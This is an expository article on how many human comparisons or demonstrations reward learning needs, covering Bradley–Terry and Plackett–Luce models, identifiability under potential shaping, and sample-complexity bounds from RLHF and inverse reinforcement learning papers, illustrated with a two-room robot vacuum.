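# How much data reward learning needs: sample complexity of learning from comparisons and from demonstrations

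## Two kinds of human data and what it means to learn a reward from them

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses human data to learn a rule that scores how good each course of action is, then acts to score well. Researchers use it when nobody can write the rule by hand, for example when scoring how helpful an answer is or how considerate a driver is. The two main kinds of data are comparisons and demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune chatbots, people choose the better of two answers. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person does the task and the system infers a goal that would explain the behaviour. Both kinds of data take human time to produce, so it matters how much of each is enough and what the least is that any method needs.

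The obvious alternative to inferring a person's goal is to copy their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell, who posed the IRL problem in 2000, as noting that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than the behaviour itself does. An inferred goal may also carry over to new surroundings better than copied behaviour, but this advantage is easily lost.

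### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. Its state is the room it is in, and in either state it has two actions, vacuuming the room or moving to the other one. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in a run, which here is three. The kitchen is dirtier, so the owner's true reward function gives 3 for each step of vacuuming the kitchen, 1 for each step of vacuuming the hall and 0 for moving.

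A policy is a rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The robot starts in the hall. Under the best policy, it moves to the kitchen at once and vacuums there twice, for a total reward of 6. A policy of vacuuming the hall three times gives a total of 3.

The owner doesn't know these numbers and has only a feeling about dirt. To give a comparison, the owner watches recordings of those two runs and says that the kitchen run is better. To give a demonstration, the owner drives the robot into the kitchen by remote control and vacuums twice. The comparison is a single either-or answer about two whole runs, while the demonstration is a list of three choices, each made in a particular room.

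Chatbots fit the same scheme with most of the machinery gone. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so the horizon is one. They also assume a linear reward, a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(s,a).$$

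For the robot, the features could mark which of the three things it is doing (vacuuming the kitchen, vacuuming the hall, moving), and the true weights are then 3, 1 and 0. For a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Learning the reward then means estimating the $d$ weights.

### How much is enough: a coin

Sample complexity is the number of data points needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The usual guarantee is PAC (probably approximately correct), meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. A coin example shows why the guarantee must allow for both a chance of failure and some error.

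Someone wants to know the probability $p$ that a coin lands heads, and estimates it by the share of heads in $n$ tosses. A fair coin can land heads every time, so no number of tosses makes a wild error impossible, and the guarantee needs its $\delta$. Nor does any finite number of tosses deliver $p$ exactly, which is why it needs an $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard tools that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out for this kind of work, limits the chance of a bad estimate $\hat p$:

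$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving gives $n=\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, $n=(\ln 40)/0.02\approx 184.4$, so 185 tosses suffice.

Reducing the error takes far more data than reducing the chance of failure. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, raises the number of tosses from 185 to 300. Cutting the error tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, raises it from 185 to 18,445. Lucky and unlucky tosses partly cancel, so the typical deviation in the number of heads grows only as $\sqrt n$, and the deviation in the share of heads shrinks as $\sqrt n/n=1/\sqrt n$. Dividing that deviation by ten therefore takes a hundred times the data. Most bounds in reward learning have this form, with further factors for the size of the problem.

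The figure of 185 is an upper bound, which means that 185 tosses are enough for one particular method, whatever the coin. It doesn't show that all 185 are necessary. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 96 for a fair coin, which is the hardest case, so about 96 would be enough for any coin.

A lower bound needs a different argument because it must hold for every possible method. The usual approach is to find two problems that look alike but have different answers. For example, one coin might have $p=0.4$ and another $p=0.6$. Anyone who can estimate a coin's bias to within less than 0.1 can tell which coin it is. Chen and colleagues give a version of Fano's lemma that sets a lower bound on the error probability of any method for this kind of identification. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly evidence for one coin over the other accumulates.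 Each toss contributes $0.2\ln 1.5\approx 0.081$, and after $n$ tosses the error probability is at least $\tfrac14 e^{-0.081n}$. Getting it below 5% takes at least 20 tosses.

So the answer lies between 20 and 185, and both figures grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Theorists would call these bounds matching despite the ninefold gap, because both grow at the same rate. They would call $1/\varepsilon^2$ the minimax rate, meaning the rate that the best possible method achieves on the worst problem in the class. Theorems on reward learning often include an unspecified constant $C$, so they show how the number of comparisons grows but can't be used to calculate that number from $d$ and $\varepsilon$ alone.

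Both bounds are also limited in what they imply for a single real problem. The lower bound concerns the hardest coins in the class. If we already know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss is enough to tell which. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the extra knowledge makes the class smaller. The upper bound covers a real problem only if that problem belongs to the class, which here means that the tosses are independent and the coin stays the same. With human data, the corresponding assumption is a model of how people choose.

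### How people choose, on paper

For comparisons the usual model is Bradley–Terry. If options $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a person prefers $A$ with probability

$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss. The better option is chosen 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3, so the vacuum's owner picks the kitchen run over the hall run about 19 times in 20. The formula also fixes the unit of reward as the gap that turns an even choice into a 73% one. The reward range is the largest gap between any two options, in these units. At a gap of 10, the worse option is chosen about once in 22,000 comparisons.

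Demonstrations have a close relative of this rule. A noisy expert in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action: its immediate reward plus the reward that the expert can expect afterwards. At the start of a run, moving to the kitchen leads to a total of 6. Vacuuming the hall first leads to 4 at best, so the gap is 2 and the noisy owner moves straight away 88% of the time.

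That calculation assumes the owner values each action as if every later step will go perfectly. In another common version, the maximum causal entropy model, the expert also allows for noise in later choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that both versions leave exactly the same things about the reward undetermined.

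Economists and machine learning researchers explain this rule for the expert's noise differently. In the economists' account, each option's value gets a private random shock at the moment of choice, and the person then takes the best option. In the machine learning account, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with matching units the two accounts produce identical behaviour, so they cannot be told apart from any record of actions. A large part of IRL theory uses neither account and assumes that the expert always acts optimally.

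The two formulas are nearly the same, except that the comparison formula contains $r$ and the demonstration formula contains $Q$, which combines the reward of a step with the value of everything that comes after it. Zhu and colleagues use this similarity to treat RLHF and one popular form of IRL together, since a comparison is a choice between two options and a demonstrated step is a choice among all the available actions.

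### What no amount of data settles

Comparisons determine the rewards of answers to a prompt only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. Adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to one prompt leaves the difference between any two of them unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, treats two such rewards as equivalent and proves that they lead to the same best policy, so the constant is harmless for training. However, a reward model's scores for answers to different prompts, such as 7 for one and 4 for the other, can't be meaningfully compared.

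With demonstrations of tasks that last several steps, the freedom is larger and stranger. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for the state in which the run has ended, and change the reward of going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ into

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and in the robot example it is 1. Give the hall a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 5:

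| What the robot does | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums the hall | 1 | 1 |
| Moves from hall to kitchen, run continues | 0 | 5 |
| Tries to leave the hall on the last step | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuums the kitchen, run continues | 3 | 3 |
| Vacuums the kitchen on the last step | 3 | −2 |
| Leaves the kitchen | 0 | −5 |

The best run still totals 6 in the right-hand column, now as 5 + 3 − 2, and the lazy run in the hall still totals 3, even though the column seems to favor entering the kitchen and penalize finishing there. The robot gets 5 on entering the kitchen and loses it on leaving or switching off, so every run from the hall keeps its total. The robot has to lose the 5 because the potential is zero at the end of a run. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this zero as the only condition on the potential when runs have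 finite length.

A noisy expert's demonstrations do not reveal the difference either. Shaping lowers the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in a given state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the choice rule by $e^{-\Phi(s)}$, which cancels. Kang gives this proof and also states the converse, which economists established first. If two rewards for states and actions produce the same noisy behaviour in the same environment, they differ only by shaping. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) says less formally that demonstrations show which actions an expert prefers in a situation but not how good the situation is.

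A demonstration from an optimal expert narrows down the reward even less. With the hall's reward fixed at 1 and the reward for moving at 0, the owner's demonstration is optimal for any kitchen reward of 1.5 or more, so 3 fits as well as 300. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Noisy choices are more informative because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, their probabilities carry information about the size of a gap. A preference that holds 73% of the time marks a gap of 1, while one that always holds is consistent with a gap of any size. This works only if the noise has the assumed form, and it measures the gap only in units of that noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, notes that a larger reward with proportionally larger noise gives the same behaviour.

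Whether comparisons leave less undetermined than demonstrations depends on what people compare. For single responses to a prompt, there is no later state, so shaping only subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every response to prompt $s$. This is the same free constant as before, and a noisy demonstrator leaves exactly as much undetermined as a person who compares. For runs of several steps, Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete runs also leave shaping free, as long as all starting states have the same potential. In the robot example, shaping did not change the totals. Only comparisons of fragments remove this freedom. If the owner compares a one-step clip of the robot entering the kitchen with one of it vacuuming the hall, they prefer the kitchen clip 27% of the time under the true reward and 98% of the time under the shaped reward. Skalse and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry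 model, enough such comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. But the owner has to score each clip purely by what happens in it, ignoring the clean kitchen that entering the kitchen leads to, which is hard for anyone to do.

None of this matters while the robot stays in the same flat, but it does matter in a flat where the kitchen door is shut and trying to leave the hall achieves nothing. The sensible policy there is to vacuum the hall three times, for a true reward of 3. But if the system learned the shaped reward and stored it by step, room and action, trying to leave the hall is still worth 5 before the last step. The robot therefore pushes at the door twice and then vacuums once, which scores 11 under the learned reward but earns a true reward of 1. More demonstrations in the old flat could not have prevented this.

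Storing the reward by outcome, with 5 for arriving in the kitchen and nothing for trying the door, does not solve the problem. In the old flat, trying the door never left the robot in the hall, so the data put no limit on the reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the new environment's dynamics differ from the old, a learned reward of this type can take any value.

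Researchers have two main remedies. One is to assume part of the reward is known. Assuming that moving is worth 0 in both rooms, for example, rules out the shaped reward in the table. Kang shows that one such anchor action per state is enough to determine all the other rewards for a noisy expert. The other is to collect more varied data. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that watching noisy experts with the same reward in two suitably different environments determines the reward up to one added constant. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that this constant is harmless only when the length of a run is fixed. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which behavior is best in a three-step run, but it would give a robot that can choose when to stop a reason to prolong the run.

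### Four targets

Many rewards fit the same data, so a theorem about learning "the reward" needs a definition of success. Theorists have used at least four definitions.

The most direct target is the vector of weights $\theta$ in a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between estimated and true weights, counting each error in proportion to how much the compared responses in the dataset differed in that weight's feature. If no comparison involved the hall, a wrong weight for the hall adds nothing to this distance.

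Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal, rather than a single reward. They define an estimate as within $\varepsilon$ if every reward in the true set is at most $\varepsilon$ away from some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. This avoids the ambiguity, but anyone using the result must still choose a reward from the set.

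A developer who wants a working product may care about neither, and only want a policy that does well in the environment where the data came from. The measure is then the suboptimality gap, the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one. The robot that never leaves the hall has a gap of 3. A robot that follows the shaped reward has a gap of 0, even though that reward is badly wrong about kitchens. Some IRL theorems guarantee only that the learned policy matches the expert's total reward, which is a weaker result if the expert is mediocre.

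The most demanding practical target is a reward that still works when the environment changes. The measure is again the suboptimality gap, now taken in the new environment. In the door example, the same shaped reward can have a gap of 0 before the door is shut and 2 afterwards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose finding the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards consistent with the data, and using that loss as the measure of robustness. The loss is zero for some combinations of data and purpose, but for others it stays large even with unlimited data of the same kind, so it makes no sense to ask how many samples are needed.

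Bounds for different targets cannot be compared by their formulas alone. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks as $1/n$ for noisy demonstrations. For comparisons, Zhu and colleagues bound the error itself, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. These are the same rate, because a squared error of order $1/n$ means an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. It is also the rate for estimating a coin's bias from $n$ flips.

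The meaning of $n$ also differs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count whole recorded runs, while Zhu and colleagues count single judgements. Metelli and colleagues count queries in which the learner may pick any state and see what the expert would do there, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

An error of $\varepsilon$ in the weights can lead to a loss of reward smaller or larger than $\varepsilon$. Estimating the kitchen's weight at 2 when the true weight is 3 is a large error, but the robot's owner loses no reward because the robot still goes to the kitchen. Zhu and colleagues construct problems where the weights steadily improve as comparisons accumulate, but the policy built on them keeps losing reward.

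## How many comparisons are enough to estimate a reward

If the reward is linear and people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons that suffices grows in proportion to $d$, the number of weights, and to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Zhu and colleagues prove this in Lemma 3.1, which also includes a factor for how lopsided people's choices can get. In worked examples, that factor can easily outweigh the other two.

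### From answers to weights

Each data point consists of a prompt, two responses and one person's choice between them. Let $x_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. The Bradley–Terry probability that the person prefers the first is then $\sigma(\theta\cdot x_i)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. The lemma concerns the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, meaning the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. These weights minimise the loss

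$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the person chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. This is ordinary logistic regression. Developers commonly train reward models on the same loss, except that they adjust the features as well as the weights.

With unlimited and varied data, the loss would be lowest at the true weights $\theta^\star$. With only $n$ noisy choices, the minimum shifts, and the proof bounds how far. Even a little noise can shift it a long way if the loss is nearly flat, so the proof needs a lower bound on the curvature as well as an upper bound on the noise.

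The curvature comes from differentiating the loss twice:

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for comparison $i$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even choice and falls towards zero as the choice becomes certain. Call its smallest possible value $\gamma$ (no relation to the discount factor, which has the same symbol). Then in every direction the loss curves at least $\gamma$ times as strongly as the matrix

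$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top,$$

the covariance of the feature differences in the dataset.

The slope of the loss at the true weights would be zero with unlimited data, but noise makes it nonzero in a finite sample. There it is an average of the $x_i$, each multiplied by the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus its true probability. These differences have mean zero and never exceed 1 in size, so they partly cancel. Zhu and colleagues use a version of Bernstein's inequality to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared length of the slope, in units matched to $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$, is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. The bound grows with $d$ because noise can push the estimate in $d$ independent directions, and each contributes about $1/n$.

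Now let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^\star$ be the error. The loss at $\hat\theta$ is no higher than at $\theta^\star$, because $\hat\theta$ minimises it. But curvature raises the loss by at least about $\gamma\|\Delta\|^2$ over that distance, so the slope must lower it by at least as much, and the most it can contribute is its own length times $\|\Delta\|$. Dividing both sides by $\gamma\|\Delta\|$ and squaring gives the result:

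$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}\le C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

The full statement also has a small term for datasets that leave some directions entirely unprobed. Higher confidence requires few extra comparisons, because $\log(1/\delta)$ is added to $d$ rather than multiplied by it. With 4,096 weights, cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.05% raises the required number of comparisons by about 0.1%.

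### Directions that nobody compared

The subscript $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ marks the data-weighted error described earlier. Written out, its square is

$$\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta\cdot x_i)^2,$$

which is the mean squared error in the estimated reward gap, taken over the pairs in the dataset. An error of 0.1 therefore means that the estimated gap between two compared responses is typically off by 0.1, enough to turn an even choice into a 52.5% one. It need not mean that each weight is off by 0.1.

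Suppose the reward has two features, length and politeness, and in every compared pair the longer response is also more polite by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. An estimate that sets the length weight 5 too high and the politeness weight 5 too low has zero error by this measure, however many comparisons there are. But it misjudges the reward gap between a long rude answer and a short polite one by 10 if they differ by one unit in each feature.

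Comparisons that rarely vary a feature are only a little better for estimating its weight than comparisons that never vary it. If one comparison in 10,000 varies a feature by one unit, and no others vary it, the estimate of its weight can be off by 10 while the overall error is only 0.1, since $10^2/10{,}000=0.1^2$. A policy that maximises the estimated reward may favour such a feature, so the policy can be bad even when the overall error is small.

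### Why obvious answers cost so much

Zhu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, so all rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$. They then state

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}},$$

which is the value of $p(1-p)$ when the reward gap is $LB$. It shrinks roughly as $e^{-LB}$, and the required number of comparisons contains $1/\gamma^2$.

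To see why lopsided choices teach so little, take a single pair of responses and ask how many independent judgements of it would measure the gap to within 0.1 (one standard error). The usual large-sample formula gives $1/(0.01\,p(1-p))$:

| True reward gap | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,214 |
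| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

We can estimate a large reward gap between two responses only from how often the worse one wins. Estimating the gap to within 0.1 takes about a hundred such wins, which become very rare as the gap grows.

Now put numbers into the lemma. Take $d=4{,}096$, the width of the last layer in some mid-sized language models, with an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a failure probability of $\delta=0.05$. The lemma leaves its constant $C$ unspecified, so set it to 1:

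$$n=\frac{4096+\ln 20}{0.01\,\gamma^2}\approx\frac{409{,}900}{\gamma^2}.$$

| | $LB=1$ | $LB=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ as printed in Lemma 3.1 | 10.6 million | 9.3 billion |
| $\gamma$ with $2LB$ in the exponents | 37 million | $2\times10^{14}$ |

The table has a second row because the printed formula seems to contain a mistake. If rewards run from $-LB$ to $LB$, two rewards can differ by as much as $2LB$. The proof in the paper's appendix uses $2LB$, and so does its Theorem 4.2, which covers the same estimator when there are two responses. The proof therefore supports the larger figures.

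Even so, the bound is looser than it needs to be, so $2\times10^{14}$ is not a forecast. One reason is that the proof allows every surprise to be as large as 1, although almost all the surprises are tiny when answers are nearly certain. Standard large-sample theory for maximum likelihood accounts for this and limits the average squared error to $d/(\gamma n)$, with one factor of $\gamma$ instead of two. This reduces the figures in the second row to about 3.9 million and 9 billion.

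The proof also treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the assumptions allow. If every comparison were close to evenly split, $p(1-p)$ would be about 0.25 and the same theory would give about 1.6 million comparisons. Tolerating an error of 0.5 instead of 0.1 would cut that by a factor of 25, to about 66,000. For the same number of weights, the number of comparisons required varies by nine orders of magnitude, depending on the range of the rewards, which pairs people see and how much error is acceptable.

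### Which pairs to compare

Lemma 3.1 generalises a result from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) about items with no features in common, such as chess players or search results. Each item has its own quality score, so $d$ is now the number of items. The items form a graph, with a link between any two that someone has compared. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ becomes the Laplacian of this graph, which records how strongly the graph's parts connect.

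The squared error measured over the compared pairs, as in Lemma 3.1, is of order $d/n$ for any connected graph. Shah and colleagues also study the error in the scores themselves, which depends on the choice of pairs. The best total squared error over all $d$ items is of order $d^2/n$. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this, and so does a star design, which compares one reference item with each of the others. A chain design, which compares each item only with its neighbours, has a much larger error, between order $d^3/n$ and order $d^4/n$.

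With 100 items of nearly equal quality, a star design compares one central item with each of the others, and a chain compares each item with the next. Both have 99 links, so 9,900 comparisons split evenly give each link 100 comparisons and a standard error of 0.2. Any two outer items in the star are two links apart, so the gap between them has a standard error of 0.28. The first and last items in the chain are 99 links apart, and the errors accumulate to give their gap a standard error of 2.0. The chain would need about 50 times as many comparisons to measure that gap as precisely as the star measures the gap between two outer items.

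Sparse designs can do as well as exhaustive ones. Comparing every pair of 100 items even once takes 4,950 comparisons. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander graph, in which each item is compared with only a few others but no large group of items is nearly cut off from the rest. In their simulations, the multiplier on $d^2/n$ stayed below 9, so the unspecified constants are modest for this problem. The bounds are less precise for some other graphs, as the gap between $d^3$ and $d^4$ shows. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that these bounds are not sharp in general, although they capture the dependence on the graph.

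The comparison graph for chatbot data is disconnected, because people compare only responses that answer the same prompt. The linear model still works, since responses to different prompts share features, and a judgement about one pair changes the estimated rewards of all the others. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the number of features instead of the number of responses, provided the features capture what people care about.

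Shah and colleagues also show that if the quality scores may be arbitrarily large, the worst-case error of every possible method grows without limit. The trouble with large reward gaps therefore doesn't come only from careless proofs, and anyone who wants to estimate the scores themselves has to assume some bound on them.

### Rankings of several responses

Instead of choosing between two responses, a labeller can rank $K$ of them. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes as repeatedly choosing the best remaining option. Each choice follows the same exponential rule as before. For one-step clips of the robot vacuuming the kitchen, vacuuming the hall and moving, with rewards 3, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct ranking is

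$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}\approx0.84\times0.73\approx0.62.$$

There are two ways to fit a reward to rankings. One maximises the probability of the full rankings. The other, which OpenAI used, splits each ranking of $K$ items into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Splitting overstates the evidence, because a labeller who has put A above B and B above C has already implied that A is above C.

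Zhu and colleagues prove that the full-ranking method and splitting rankings into pairs both converge on the true weights, because under Plackett–Luce each pair follows Bradley–Terry exactly. In large samples the full-ranking method has the smaller variance. They tested this on simulated rewards with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. As the data grew, the full-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. Their finite-sample bounds instead favor splitting, because the bound on squared error for the full-ranking method has an extra factor of $K^4$ (6,561 for $K=9$). They attribute this factor to a loose analysis, and the simulations support that explanation.

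The Plackett–Luce formula gives the number of comparisons a ranking is worth, at least for responses of equal quality, which none of these bounds does. Picking the best of $k$ equally good responses gives $1-1/k$ units of statistical information about their rewards, so a single comparison gives half a unit. A ranking of $K$ responses is a series of such picks, first from $K$ responses, then from $K-1$, and so on down to two. Adding up the information from each pick makes a ranking of four worth about 3.8 independent comparisons and a ranking of nine about 12.3. Splitting these rankings into pairs produces 6 and 36 pairs, so counting pairs overstates the size of a dataset of nine-response rankings by a factor of about three.

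In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove a similar saving in another way. Under Plackett–Luce, pairs within a ranking that share no response are independent, so a ranking of $K$ responses contains about $K/2$ independent comparisons. Their method uses this by having a labeller rank many copies of the same two items at once. They doubt that it would work with people, since someone who has placed one copy of A above B is unlikely to judge the next copy independently.

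Asking only for the favourite gains much less. The best of $K$ carries less than one unit of information however large $K$ is, so it is never worth more than two comparisons between equally good responses. Shah and colleagues prove in general that when people choose the best of a small fixed number of items, that number affects only the constant in the bound. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) likewise finds no faster rate of learning from winners of larger sets than from pairs. Labellers could also name, say, their top three of nine, but *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) analyses only full rankings and single winners and leaves the cases in between as an open question. People struggle to keep many options in mind, which limits $K$, and Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

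### Whole runs

For tasks with several steps, a person may compare two complete runs. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to this case by replacing the features of a response with the sum of the features over a run. The estimation error has the same form, but the largest possible gap between two runs is now $2HLB$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so $1/\gamma$ grows like $e^{2HLB}$. (The lemma as printed leaves this growing term out of $\gamma$, but without it the result would not reduce to the one-step case, as the paper notes that it should.)

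With $LB=1$, the factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91 for one step, 164,000 for three and $2.4\times10^{17}$ for ten. It grows this fast because the assumptions limit the reward of each step but let the total grow with the length of the run. If a task's total reward stays within a fixed range however many steps it takes, the exponent doesn't grow. Even in a long task, the runs being compared can also be close in reward. The owner would prefer the robot's best run to its worst, which earns nothing, 99.8% of the time, so that comparison would reveal little. Comparing the best run with one closer in reward, such as vacuuming the hall once before moving to the kitchen, would reveal more.

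Another option is to ask the labeller which of two actions is better in a given state, taking into account everything that will follow. Zhu and colleagues show that the one-step bound applies again if the action's long-run value $Q$ is linear in the features and satisfies the limits assumed in the one-step case. The labeller has to do the planning, though, and the method learns $Q$ rather than the reward.

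### Turning comparisons into rewards

All these results assume a dataset that has already been collected. For a robot that learns by trial and error, the reward matters only for the runs that come up in training. Wang and colleagues use this in a procedure that gives an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm a numerical reward for each run and queries a human judge only when necessary.

The procedure first executes a random policy once and keeps the resulting run as a baseline. It also keeps a list of candidate reward functions that fit the human's answers so far. When the algorithm submits a new run, the procedure checks how much the candidates' estimates of the reward gap between that run and the baseline differ. If the estimates are close, it returns any one of them without asking the human. Otherwise, the human compares the run with the baseline many times. The procedure then converts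 the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, and removes the candidates that no longer fit.

The human cannot be called on for new runs indefinitely, because each call removes some of the disagreement. For a linear reward with $d$ weights, roughly $d$ runs are enough to settle the rest. Each of those runs needs a number of repeated judgements that is itself proportional to $d$, so the total number of human judgements is of order

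$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $g(\varepsilon)$ is the error in the reward figures that the learning algorithm can tolerate and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the choice curve, which plays the same part as $\gamma$. The algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with true rewards.

In this sense, Wang and colleagues answer no to the question in their title. The number of human judgements depends on how complicated the reward is, and not directly on how much practice the algorithm needs. A robot might need millions of runs to learn its way around a large building, but if its reward has only three weights, its owner has no more comparisons to judge than in a small building.

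Learning can still take more human judgements than practice runs. With a finite number of states and actions and a separate reward for each combination, Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ practice runs and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ judgements, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, that is a hundred times as many judgements as runs, before counting $1/\alpha^2$. Many of the judgements must also repeat the same comparison. With ten weights, a tolerance of 0.1 and reward gaps of at most 1, each uncertain run needs about 26,000 independent judgements against the same baseline, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues also give a method built around a particular learning algorithm. It needs far fewer judgements when the reward is complicated, but the number also rises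 when it is harder to learn how the environment works.

Their guarantee requires the exact shape of the choice curve to be known and the curve to have some slope everywhere in the relevant range. Wang and colleagues prove that neither condition can simply be dropped. With as few as two candidate curves, the data may not determine the best policy. The same is true if people always choose the better option. Suppose an owner always prefers run A to run B and run B to run C. A robot choosing between a certain B and an even gamble on A or C needs to know how much better A is, which error-free answers never show.

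### Escaping the exponential

The exponential dependence on the reward range is a problem for language models, where one answer is often plainly right and another plainly wrong. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced SE-POPO, which gathers comparisons as it learns and is the first such method whose guarantee grows only polynomially with the range.

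They say the problem is that earlier methods often chose poor opponents. Suppose the starting model's answer has reward 0, a decent new answer has reward 7 and the best answer has reward 8. Against the starting model's answer, the two new answers win 99.91% and 99.97% of the time, and telling those rates apart takes a very large number of comparisons. Against the decent answer, the best answer wins 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would usually show that it is better.

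SE-POPO therefore keeps raising the standard of the opponent. It begins with the starting model as the opponent and trains a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would. That policy becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. Even against a weak opponent, each round improves the reward by at least a constant amount. Once the opponent is good enough, small differences in win rate correspond to small differences in reward, and the exponential factor drops out of the conversion between them. The total number of comparisons is of order

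$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions.

When $R_{\max}$ is 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million, while $e^{R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 and $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is how $1/\gamma^2$ grows, is about 485 million. So for moderate ranges the new guarantee may not be the smaller one. It matters because it shows that exponential growth is avoidable.

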